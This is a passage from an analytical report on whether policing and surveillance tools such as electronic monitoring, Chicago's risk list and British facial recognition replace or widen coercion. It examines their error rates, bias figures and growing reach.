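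Monitoring can appear to save the county money even if most of the people monitored would otherwise have been at home. Rivera puts the cost of monitoring at about $15 a day and of jail at about $150, so monitoring 100 people costs as much as jailing ten. On those figures, the programme would break even if 90 of the 100 would otherwise have been at home. But the county still has to pay for guards and buildings when a bed empties. Rivera estimates that a county saves only about $30 a day per empty bed in the short run, so the programme would break even only if 50 of the 100 would otherwise have been in jail.

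Cook County used monitors unusually often, which supports the view that many of these people could have gone home without one. New York City and Los Angeles have much larger justice systems but monitored only hundreds of pretrial defendants, according to a review published by Cook County (2022). The mix of charges has since changed. In Rivera's data, 57 percent of monitored defendants faced a charge of drug possession. By May 2026, more than half faced charges involving violence or weapons, according to Axios' *246 on electronic monitoring missing in Cook County* (2026). Illinois now also sets a higher standard of risk for pretrial monitoring and requires a review every 60 days (Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring*). The programme has about 3,000 people on it and may now include more defendants whom a judge would otherwise have jailed, but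 nobody has repeated Rivera's analysis on them.

People can support electronic monitoring without supporting its use on those who would otherwise have been released without it. The Niskanen Center's *A Step in the Right Detection* proposes having many fewer people in jail and fewer under supervision, but putting monitors on a much larger fraction of those still supervised. Rivera's results fit the first part of that plan well, but they give less reason to put monitors on people who are already free.

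### How many people wear monitors

No US agency counts everyone on electronic monitoring. The fullest estimate is in *People on Electronic Monitoring* (Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler, 2024), which uses records from all 50 states and more than 500 counties. The report was produced for the Vera Institute of Justice, a research group that wants less incarceration. The table compares the report's figures with the government's midyear count of people in local jails and the number of people in ICE detention. The criminal column includes people on probation and parole as well as those awaiting trial.

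| | Monitored, criminal cases | In local jails | Monitored by ICE | Detained by ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 122,900 | 734,500 | 101,600 | 55,200 (August) |
| 2021 | 150,700 | 636,300 | 103,900 | 15,300 (April) |
| 2022 | No count | 663,100 | Over 340,000 (November) | About 30,000 (November) |

Between 2019 and 2021, the number of people in jail fell by 98,000, while the number monitored by criminal courts and agencies rose by 28,000. Even if everyone added to monitoring would otherwise have been in jail, monitoring would explain less than a third of the fall. Most of the rest came from the pandemic, when police arrested fewer people and jails released many. In Portland, Oregon, the jail population fell by 37 percent in a year while the number of people on monitors fell by more than half, so the city reduced its jail population without expanding monitoring.

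The immigration figures point more clearly to net-widening. ICE increased its monitoring nearly fourfold between 2015 and 2019, and by August 2019 it was also detaining 55,000 people. In November 2022 it monitored more than ten times as many people as it detained. Refilling every bed used in August 2019 would have let ICE hold about 25,000 more people, or 7 percent of those it was monitoring. Without monitoring, most of the others would have been free while they waited for a hearing, unless Congress had paid for many more beds or officials had turned more people away at the border. But monitoring was usually light. By early 2023 nearly 90 percent of those monitored checked in through a phone app, and under 2 percent wore a GPS device.

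ICE later took many people off the app, and had 194,427 people enrolled in its alternatives to detention in fiscal 2023, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Immigration Detention and Alternatives to Detention*. By late 2025 ICE was monitoring about 180,000 people and detaining more than 65,000, according to TRAC, a data project that began at Syracuse University. Detention had roughly doubled since 2022, so monitoring had not stopped it from growing. Agents booked 365,500 people into detention in 2025, 30 percent more than the year before (USAFacts' *Immigration enforcement* (2026)).

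ICE's monitoring has become harsher. *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that ICE has been moving people from the cheap phone app to GPS ankle monitors. The number of ankle monitors rose by 76 percent in a year (Shakur, 2026, *ICE ankle monitor use jumped 76% in one year*). If the total number of people monitored has stayed roughly level, the same people are living under tighter control. The company that supplies the monitors also runs more ICE detention centres than any other, so it earns money whether officials choose monitoring or detention. Managers could make this change without any new prediction about who would flee, as they could when ICE removed the release setting from its risk software.

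### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013 the Chicago police began a pilot programme to prevent shootings by predicting who would be involved in them. A model built at the Illinois Institute of Technology ranked people by their risk of gun violence, using data on who had been arrested alongside past homicide victims. The 426 people ranked highest made up the Strategic Subject List. District commanders received the names and were supposed to intervene, for instance with a home visit to deliver a warning and offer social services.

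*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot by matching people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city's homicide trend did not change. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to find leads for unsolved shootings.

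If the listed people arrested for shootings had committed them, the list helped police solve serious crimes, and the arrests were not wrongful harm. But if officers looked first at listed people and stopped once they had a plausible suspect, some of the arrests may have been mistakes. The evaluation can't show which happened, because it counted arrests and did not establish guilt. It also matched listed people with a comparison group on recorded facts, so the listed people may have been more dangerous in ways the records missed. The programme was meant partly to protect the people on the list, but the evaluation found more arrests among them and no detectable protection.

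People on the list were murdered at nearly 50 times the rate for the whole city, but the list included very few of the city's murder victims. Of the 405 people murdered in Chicago in the year from March 2013, three were among the 426 people on the list. A longer list would have included more of the victims, but also more false positives.

The police did lengthen the list. Later versions scored people from 0 to 500, and the data that the city published in 2017 covered 398,684 people, drawn from four years of arrests. Anyone the police arrested and fingerprinted could get a score, even if the case ended without a conviction. The size of the list overstates the growth in coercion, because a low score may have had no effect on a person's life, and police leaders said they were concentrating on about 1,400 people. But officers could look up a person's score at every later encounter, and the department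 did not have to decide in advance whose scores would matter.

Chicago police stopped using the list and a successor model in November 2019. In January 2020, the city's Office of Inspector General reported that the scores were unreliable, that the department had not properly trained officers to use them, and that it had poor controls over who could see them. The office also warned that the models may have attached negative consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction. A more accurate model would have addressed the unreliable scores but not the other problems.

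### Gang raids and street stops in New York

New York offers the best case for the opposite view, that precise enforcement can replace mass enforcement. During the 2010s its police carried out "gang takedowns", coordinated raids in which they arrested suspected gang members so that prosecutors could charge them with conspiracy. Chalfin, LaForest and Kaplan (2021), in *Can Precision Policing Reduce Gun Violence?*, found that gun violence in and around public housing fell by about a third in the first year after a raid. They estimate that the raids explain nearly a quarter of the decline in gun violence in the city's public housing over eight years. Recorded street stops fell by 98 percent over roughly the same period, from 685,724 in 2011.

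If the gang raids made the stops unnecessary, far fewer innocent people faced coercion. That is hard to show because other pressures were also reducing stops at the time. Stops began to fall in 2012, amid lawsuits and growing political criticism. In August 2013, a federal judge ruled in *Floyd v. City of New York* that the department's stops were unconstitutional and racially discriminatory, and appointed a monitor to oversee reform. Bill de Blasio, who had campaigned against the tactic, became mayor in January 2014 and dropped the city's appeal. Stops fell to about 46,000 that year. Under this much pressure, the department would have cut stops even without the raids.

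New York may not have needed to replace most of the stops. MacDonald, Fagan and Geller (2016) studied the zones where the city had concentrated extra officers and found that the extra officers reduced crime, but that most of the investigative stops did not play an important part. This agrees with the simulation by Goel and colleagues, in which a small share of stops would have found most of the weapons. Defenders of precision policing reasonably reply that politicians might have brought back mass stops if shootings had risen, and that the raids helped to prevent that, but nobody has tested this claim.

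A raid is also much harsher than a stop. Most people whom officers stopped left within minutes, while a conspiracy conviction can mean years in prison, and conspiracy law allows prosecutors to charge people who never fired a gun. In the biggest raid, in the Bronx in 2016, prosecutors charged 120 people. Howell and Bustamante (2019) reviewed the court records and found that prosecutors did not allege gang membership for about half of them. "Precision" describes the aim of such raids, so someone still has to check how often they hit the right people. Even so, it would take a very large number of wrongful prosecutions to match the harm of several hundred thousand needless stops a year, and the fall in shootings also spared people in the same neighbourhoods.

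### Working out what would have happened otherwise

To distinguish substitution from net-widening, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to each person without the tool. The simplest way is to compare a court's decisions before and after it began using monitors. If it used to release 50 of every 100 defendants and jail the other 50, and now releases 35, jails 35 and monitors 30, then without monitors half of those 30 would have been released and half jailed.

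Rivera (2025) applies this reasoning to the introduction of the new bond in June 2013, in the appendix to the published version of the Cook County study. Some defendants would be released, and others jailed, whether or not monitors existed. The rest move to a monitor, either from release or from jail. A monitored defendant's charges, record and age roughly indicate which of the two they would otherwise have faced. But in September 2013, reforms also urged the court to hold fewer people who simply couldn't pay bail. Some of the defendants who seem to have moved from jail to a monitor might therefore have been released anyway, which would overstate how often monitors replaced jail. Rivera's comparison of judges avoids this problem because it compares decisions made in the same months.

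Police lists are harder to study in this way, because hardly anyone records what officers would have done without them. An agency could collect this information by asking officials to write down their decision before they see a score or have the option of a monitor. An official who wanted the programme to look humane could write "jail" every time, so the agency would also need to carry out the written decision in a small random share of cases and see how many people went to jail.

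## Official figures on live facial recognition in Britain

Live facial recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera against a list, whereas Chicago's list affected people only when an officer looked up their score or a commander acted on their name. British police publish how many faces they scan, how many alerts they receive and how many of those alerts are wrong, so readers can track both errors and the number of faces scanned over the same years.

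### From watchlist to stop

London's Metropolitan Police first tried live facial recognition in 2016 and now use it several times a week. Officers prepare a watchlist no more than 24 hours before each deployment and delete it afterwards, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. They usually park a van fitted with cameras on a busy street and put up signs. The software sends an alert when a passing face's similarity score with a watchlist picture reaches the threshold, normally 0.64. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person and check their identity. If a face matches nobody on the watchlist, the system deletes that person's data immediately.

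People may be on the watchlist because a court has issued a warrant for them, because the police want to question them, or because they are living under court-imposed conditions, as many sex offenders do. Keeping the list current was hard in the early trials, when officers copied records by hand from several databases. Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) describes people whom the cameras flagged for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for a lesser offence that would probably not have put them on the list.

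The Metropolitan Police seems to use much the same watchlist everywhere, although it calls each one "bespoke" and "intelligence-led". Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records every deployment from 6 January to 16 October. All but one of the lists had between 16,800 and 18,800 entries, and lists for different places on the same day usually differed by fewer than 50. On 7 July the list for Shepherd's Bush had 18,083 entries, and the list for Ilford, on the other side of the city, had 18,082.

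### Errors per scan and errors per alert

Fussey and Murray watched six of the force's ten trial deployments between June 2018 and February 2019 and analysed 42 alerts. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. Officers are supposed to filter out false alerts before stopping anyone, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped had been wrongly matched.

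Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported the result as 81 percent inaccurate and noted that the force attacked the findings. That percentage counts the 20 unchecked alerts as wrong, though some may have been right. It is certain only that at least a third of the alerts were false.

The force's later results are far better than those from its trials. The table compares the trials with the year covered by *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (Metropolitan Police, 2025) and *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025).

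| | Trials, June 2018 to February 2019 | September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 6 | 203 |
| Faces scanned | – | About 3.1 million |
| Alerts | 42 | 2,077 |
| Alerts known to be false | 14 | 10 |
| People stopped after a false alert | 14 | 6 |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | At least 33% | 0.5% |
| False alerts as a share of faces scanned | – | 0.0003% |

Officers spoke to each of the six people for less than five minutes, and nobody was arrested because of a false alert.

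The force publicises the rate in the last row, one false alert for every 310,000 faces scanned. Critics prefer the rate in the row above it, which is one in 208 alerts. The per-scan rate is effectively the false positive rate, because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist, and it can be tiny even for a system that never finds anyone. The per-alert rate is 100 percent minus precision.

Error rates per scan and per alert can differ widely, as a trial at London railway stations shows. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that opposes the technology. The error rate was 0.0003 percent per scan, as low as the Metropolitan Police's, but 100 percent per alert.

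The per-scan rate is the chance that the cameras wrongly flag a passer-by. The per-alert rate is the chance that an alert is wrong, which helps an officer judge how far to trust it. Both are now low in the Metropolitan Police's figures, so the improvement holds whichever rate is used.

The fall in the error rate since the trials could still depend on how the force classifies alerts. The 2026 record lists about 50 alerts that officers believed were correct but never confirmed, three times the number of confirmed false alerts. If all of them were wrong, the error rate per alert would rise from 0.6 to 2.3 percent, still far below the rate in the trials.

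### Who is wrongly flagged and who is missed

Eight of the ten people the cameras wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. The force replied that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

Ten is a small number, but whether chance can explain eight out of ten depends on who walked past the cameras. If 30 percent of passers-by were Black, chance would produce a result at least this lopsided about once in 630 tries. If half were Black, it would do so about once in 18. The force's reply is convincing only if around half the people it scanned were Black. About 14 percent of Londoners are Black, though the share is much higher in some of the places where the force deploys most. As in South Wales, nobody counted the crowds by ethnicity.

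The force's better argument is that the National Physical Laboratory found its software balanced across ethnic groups at the thresholds it uses. The imbalance could instead come from the watchlist, since the system can wrongly flag only people who look like someone on it. A list with many Black faces would produce more false alerts among Black passers-by even if the software worked equally well on every face. Innocent Black people would face the extra stops whether the software or the watchlist caused them.

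London's figures also leave out people on the watchlist who walk past without setting off an alert, because nobody knows who they were. Essex Police, which covers the county north-east of London, commissioned a study that could count such misses. Cambridge researchers put some of 188 actors on the watchlist and sent all 188 past the force's cameras. At the threshold the force used on the street, the system recognised 50.7 percent of the actors on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

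False alerts were also very rare in the Essex study, and a high threshold would explain both results. But the system recognised Black people on the watchlist significantly more often than others on it. Four of the six people it misidentified were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender passing the cameras was more likely to be identified if Black. Even if every alert were correct, such a system would catch a larger share of Black suspects than of white ones.

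Essex Police paused its deployments, worked with the supplier to update the software, and now says it is confident it can restart. The National Physical Laboratory later tested software from the same supplier and found that it recognised 89 percent of listed people at the same threshold, with no significant difference between ethnic groups. The laboratory may have tested a newer version, and the test conditions may have been easier than those on a street in Chelmsford.

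The laboratory also found that the software wrongly flagged one person in 57,000 with 1,800 pictures on the watchlist, and one in 5,700 with 18,000. In London, the longest list in the trials that Fussey and Murray watched had 2,401 entries, while a typical one now has about 18,000. Better software and a strict threshold have had to offset the extra errors that the longer list would otherwise have caused.

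### How far the cameras have spread

Police in England and Wales scanned about 3 million faces between 2015 and the end of 2023, and 10.3 million between January 2024 and late September 2025, according to an analysis by the consultancy Leapwise, summarised in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025). Someone who passes a camera twice counts as two faces in these totals.

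False alerts outnumbered true ones in every year from 2017 to 2020. In the first nine months of 2025 there were 1,898 true alerts and 13 false ones. Ten forces had used live facial recognition by then, and Wilding and Booth report 13 or more in 2026. They also report that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced a fivefold increase in vans to 50 in January 2026. The Home Office has since described an £11 million investment that triples the number of vans.

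In London alone, the 2026 record lists 295 deployments and about 4.65 million faces in just over nine months, already about 50% more faces than in the whole of 2024–25. At the Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival held each August, alerts rose from 98 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, and resulting arrests rose from 61 to 129. One of the 2026 alerts is known to have been false. The eight deployments around the festival that year scanned about 293,000 faces.

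The number of arrests per face scanned varies by area. The force deployed the technology 23 times in the West End in 2026, at places such as Oxford Circus, Leicester Square and Tottenham Court Road, and made one arrest for every 8,000 faces scanned. In the rest of London it made one for every 2,800. Crowds of shoppers and tourists probably include a smaller share of people on the watchlist, so the police have to scan more innocent people for each arrest.

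In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police has mounted cameras on lampposts at both ends of the main shopping street. The cameras run only while officers are present, but staff monitor the pictures remotely, which frees the vans for use elsewhere. During the pilot the force wrote in *100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon* that it had "currently no plans" to extend it to other areas. It has kept the cameras in Croydon, and the record lists 18 more deployments on that street between April and mid-October. The record does not separate fixed cameras from vans, so it is unclear whether any of the West End deployments used fixed ones.

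The range of uses is growing too. The Metropolitan Police has announced a six-month trial in which a small number of frontline and custody officers can use facial recognition to identify a particular person. In October 2026 Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that finds and removes people with no right to be in Britain, set rules for its own live deployments. According to *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026), the rules cover watchlists, cooperation with the police and accuracy thresholds. A match can therefore lead to detention and removal as well as criminal prosecution.

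### Whom the police arrest

Of the 962 people arrested in London in 2024–25, 549 were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the Metropolitan Police and 85 had breached court-imposed conditions. These figures add up to 981, so some people were probably counted in more than one group. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls, including rape and strangulation. People can also be on the list for much less serious offences, and the force described an earlier year's arrests as covering offences "ranging from shoplifting to rape".

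Fussey and Murray point out that "wanted" covers two groups whose cases have had different levels of scrutiny. A court has looked at the cases in one group, while officers want to question many of the people in the other. A false alert means only that the system matched the wrong face. If the system correctly finds a suspect who turns out to be innocent, the figures include a true alert and an arrest.

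By the time the force had made 2,100 arrests, it had charged or cautioned over 1,400 people. The remaining third were not all mistaken arrests, because some cases were still open and people arrested on a court warrant may already have been charged. But these outcomes are a better guide to wrongful arrests than the number of false alerts.

Breaches of conditions are a small share of the total, but they are the clearest example of how the cameras extend control over people not suspected of a new crime. At the 2025 Carnival, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach. In 2026 they stopped 86 and arrested seven. About nine in ten of the people stopped were apparently keeping to their conditions.

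Some of the breaches were technical, though not necessarily trivial. One man convicted of stalking had been ordered not to hide his internet history. The cameras identified him in Lewisham, officers found a private browsing app on his phone, and he is serving 20 months in prison. Another man, arrested in Croydon, had breached the conditions of an electronic tag. The cameras can therefore make the monitoring described in the previous section stricter without any change to the tag.

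Defenders can reply that courts impose these conditions to protect victims, and that the conditions protect nobody unless they are enforced. The Croydon pilot led to 37 arrests for breaching such conditions. If the total of 173 arrests includes these 37, they made up about a fifth of it, compared with a tenth across London the year before.

Police took no action after about 1,000 of the 2,878 alerts in the 2026 record, many of them correct. Big Brother Watch's legal officer was right to object that most people flagged in the 2025 report were not wanted for arrest, since there were 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests. Most of the others were on the list for other reasons, so the force does not count them as false positives, but the police could still stop them on an ordinary walk down the street.

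### The fall in crime in Croydon

The force reports that crime in the pilot area fell 10.5 percent compared with the same six months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls fell 21 percent. The Home Office repeated both figures when it announced plans for a new law. Neither announcement mentions a comparison with a similar area without the cameras, so the figures don't show how far crime would have fallen anyway.

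Several other explanations are possible. Crime may have been falling across London. The force chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and places chosen when crime is unusually high tend to improve anyway. Each operation brought extra officers to the high street, which can reduce crime even without cameras. The force had also used facial recognition in Croydon during the comparison year, making roughly 150 arrests with it between the start of 2024 and the pilot.

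At one arrest every 35 minutes, the 173 arrests took about 100 hours of operation, or around 2 percent of the hours in six months. If the cameras did cut crime by a tenth, most of the effect must have come at times when they were off. This is possible, because 61 percent of the offences behind the arrests took place in Croydon, and jailing a few prolific offenders can noticeably reduce crime in a small area. To test this, the force could compare Croydon with other town centres that had similar crime trends before October 2025. It could also choose at random which hotspots get cameras next.

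London had 97 murders in 2025, its lowest rate per person on record, and Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, listed facial recognition among the reasons, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. He also credited detective work and action against organised crime, and the murder rate alone cannot show how much each contributed.

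### The High Court ruling and the planned law

In 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the London force's policy. Big Brother Watch brought the case with a man whom the cameras had wrongly identified in February 2024. The South East Londoner reported that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. His experience was much worse than the brief conversations described in the force's later figures.

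According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that the force's live facial recognition policy complied with human rights law and had clear and effective safeguards. The Court of Appeal had objected to the discretion left to officers in South Wales. A force can meet that objection by writing tighter rules, but it can still scan more people under them.

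In November 2026, the government promised a law that would give police and other public bodies specific powers and duties, along with a single independent watchdog (Home Office, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, 2026). The watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. Forces would have to follow a legal code of practice and use only technology that had passed independent tests for bias. They could deploy facial recognition only where officers believed that wanted people might be present.

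That last condition would probably rule out very little. The list has about 18,000 entries, so wanted people might be present on almost any busy London street. Only two of the 295 deployments in the 2026 record produced no alerts. Capping the length of the list, or setting a minimum seriousness for the offences that put people on it, would do more to limit the technology's reach.

William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He also expects facial recognition to spread to body-worn cameras, drones and existing camera networks. The law could therefore both restrain the technology and give police a firmer basis for using more of it.

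Supporters have a strong case on the arrests themselves. Police used the cameras to find a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years after an assault case, and a man wanted for rape in Croydon. The force argues that such people might otherwise have stayed free or taken officers much longer to find. Its figures do not show how many of them it would have caught without the cameras.

Supporters can also point to public opinion. In a 2019 survey by the London Police Ethics Panel, cited by Fussey and Murray, 57 percent of Londoners found police use of the technology acceptable. In surveys by the mayor's office for 2024–25, about 80 percent supported it. The questions may have differed, but the rise is consistent with the idea that people are more willing to accept wider use of a technology they believe is accurate.

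Opponents object mainly to the scanning. Big Brother Watch says the cameras treat "millions of innocent people like suspects", and Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, called in February 2026 for a pause in their expansion (London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026)). The force responds that it deletes the data of people who do not match, which addresses the risk of building up records of their movements but not the objection to the scanning itself.

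### Whether errors fell while reach grew

Officers wrongly stopped 14 people in six trial deployments and six people in the 203 deployments of 2024–25. Wrongful stops fell in total as well as per alert, so the growth in scanning did not cancel out the gain in accuracy.

Since then, accuracy has stopped improving while scanning has continued to grow. The 2026 figures in the table are full-year projections that assume the pace so far continues.

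| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 2026, at the pace of January to mid-October |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | About 380 |
| Faces scanned | 3.1 million | 6.0 million |
| False alerts per million faces | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| False alerts | 10 | About 22 |
| Arrests | 962 | About 1,900 |

The small rise in the error rate could easily be chance. False alerts doubled because scans doubled, as the formula for wrongful cases predicts when the error rate stays flat. There are still very few false alerts, with about 88 arrests for each known one, so almost all the growth in coercion involves people whom the cameras identified correctly.

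Whether that growth is welcome depends heavily on what those people had done. When a member of the public asked about Carnival arrests, the force said its deployment records do not include the type of crime, though it hopes to publish this in future (Metropolitan Police). Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the extra arrests are mostly for serious violence or for minor offences that officers would once have left alone.

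## Wrongful arrests and inspections of facial recognition searches

British police also run retrospective searches, usually on a face from CCTV or a phone. They mainly search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. As in Jacksonville, some officers have treated the results as identifications.

### Why a search finds someone who is not there

The software gives every photograph in the database a similarity score and lists the highest-scoring ones. Some face always scores highest, even if the culprit has never been arrested. If officers set no threshold and ask for 200 candidates, a search for someone who is not in the database returns 200 people who did not commit the crime.

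For its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police were using on the national database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own picture was in the database, and the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer's picture was not in the database, so any face the software returned was wrong. The table shows how the results changed with the threshold.

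| Threshold | Right person found, when present | Wrong face returned, when absent | Same, Black women | Same, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a setting of 0.80, the software also returned wrong faces more often for Asian people than for white people, and more often for people under 42 than for older people. The rate of wrong faces was 0.4 percent for Black men, much lower than for Black women.

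News reports often cite the finding that wrong matches were almost 100 times more frequent for Black women than for white women. That ratio comes from a match threshold of 0.80. At 0.70 the ratio is only about five to one, but seven in ten searches for Black women return a wrong face, far more than at 0.80. Raising the threshold can therefore increase the ratio between groups while reducing wrong matches in every group.

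The laboratory also estimated which innocent people would be wrongly matched if police searched for the same mix of people they arrest. Black women made up about 1 percent of those arrested but 9 percent of the wrong faces at the top of the list, at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men made up 7 percent of those arrested and 27 percent of the wrong faces. The test database held equal numbers of each group, whereas the real police database presumably holds far more white men, so the imbalance in practice is probably smaller.

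The test's error rates are also hard to apply to police work because the conditions differed. The real database is about 100 times larger, which gives each search many more chances to find a lookalike. The volunteers' photographs were clear, but a CCTV still may be blurred or taken from above, and a poor image changes the scores of both right and wrong faces. The laboratory did not test the officers who review the candidates.

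### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

The Home Office had the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026). In December 2025, Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed what happened between those dates by publishing internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces.

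Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold for suggesting matches, at which most of the bias disappeared. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but recorded a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

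The council had only changed the threshold on the same software, though Wilding and Boffey describe the forces as rejecting "a more accurate version". The Home Office later reported about 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, the stricter setting would have produced candidates in about 3,500 searches a month and the looser one in about 14,000.

Whether the forces' complaint was justified depends on how many of the missing 10,500 searches would have found the right person. On the laboratory's clear photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the wrong results and fewer than 2% of the right ones. If the same was true of police images, nearly all the lost leads were wrong people. But the right person can also score low on a poor image, so the stricter setting must have removed some real suspects.

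The best available evidence comes from Scotland, which counted what its searches led to. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found that 4,006 searches in 2023–24, nearly all of them on the national database, produced 81 matches or leads, or 2 percent. If Scottish searches returned candidates as often as the national average at the time, officers looked through more than 25 sets of candidates for each useful one. Scottish officers may have failed to record some successes. Even so, a setting that returned candidates in 14 percent of searches could easily have allowed a 2 percent success rate. Nobody has published a count of how many real leads that setting lost.

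### The official reply and the replacement

The Home Office published the laboratory's findings in December 2025. Its *Summary* (2025) said that at the threshold police used, the software found the right person in over 99 percent of searches where that person was in the database, and that it was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". Officials would not tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold was, but the laboratory's figures show a success rate above 99 percent only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

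The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and both are supposed to look for other evidence before anyone acts. The police reissued their guidance on these checks after the test. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

Two official bodies were less reassured. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee forces, said that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design" (APCC (2025)). Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not heard about the bias until late November 2025, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. By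 then the Home Office had known for about 20 months.

The government has bought a replacement from the French company Idemia. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the new software can be set to search accurately with no significant difference between groups. The software was due to start operational testing in early 2026. In November 2026, inspectors found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that the old software was running during at least part of their inspection.

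Better software should let officers keep a strict threshold and lose fewer leads. But the same document leaves later changes to the national settings to the police, "as a matter of operational policy". Under the planned law, police could run software at a different threshold from the one at which it passed its bias test, unless the legal code of practice also fixes the threshold.

### Better software, then more searches

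Searches of the national database grew slowly at first, from 3,360 in 2014 to nearly 20,000 in 2021 (Wilding, 2026, *The rise of facial recognition policing*). The Home Office upgraded the search software in 2021, and its tests the next year found a sevenfold increase in correct matches. Police ran 85,000 searches in 2022 and more than 250,000 in 2024. They ran 291,341 in the year to March 2026, according to police inspectorate figures cited by CaraComp (2026), a company that sells face-matching software.

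This is one of the clearest cases in which use expanded after a tool improved. The timing does not prove that better accuracy caused the growth, because the government was also pushing for more searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the databases before closing any investigation. But neither the government nor the inspectorate would have had much reason to promote a tool that rarely found anyone. As use expanded, searches also seem to have returned possible matches more often. According to CaraComp, 74 percent returned at least one, up from 56 percent before the 2024 threshold change. A lower threshold, a larger database or clearer images could each explain the rise.

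The databases that police search are expanding too. Police also search passport and immigration photographs, and a bill before Parliament in April 2026 would have opened the way to searching driving licences. People can appear in any of these databases without ever having dealt with the police. Police also hold custody photographs that they should have deleted. A judge ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping pictures of people they had released without charge, and in 2021 the biometrics commissioner found that forces still kept most custody images indefinitely, whether or not the person had been convicted.

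### What the inspectors found

The government asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. Its November 2026 report covers those forces and the National Crime Agency. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes the main findings.

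Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which made the results less reliable. Forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, and according to CaraComp, officers did not always log their searches.

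These findings considerably weaken the Home Office's defence, which relies on officers knowing that a match is only a lead. But the inspectors described a small number of bad cases, which does not show that most officers got this wrong. Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead on facial recognition, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". The data protection regulator had meanwhile audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

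Better software can only partly solve the problem of poor images. Staffordshire Police told Wilding it had searched with composite pictures, the modern version of a police artist's sketch. One of the academics who developed the composite system said recognition rates were very poor. A search from a composite compares the database with a witness's memory, so it can combine the errors of both.

### From a candidate to a cell

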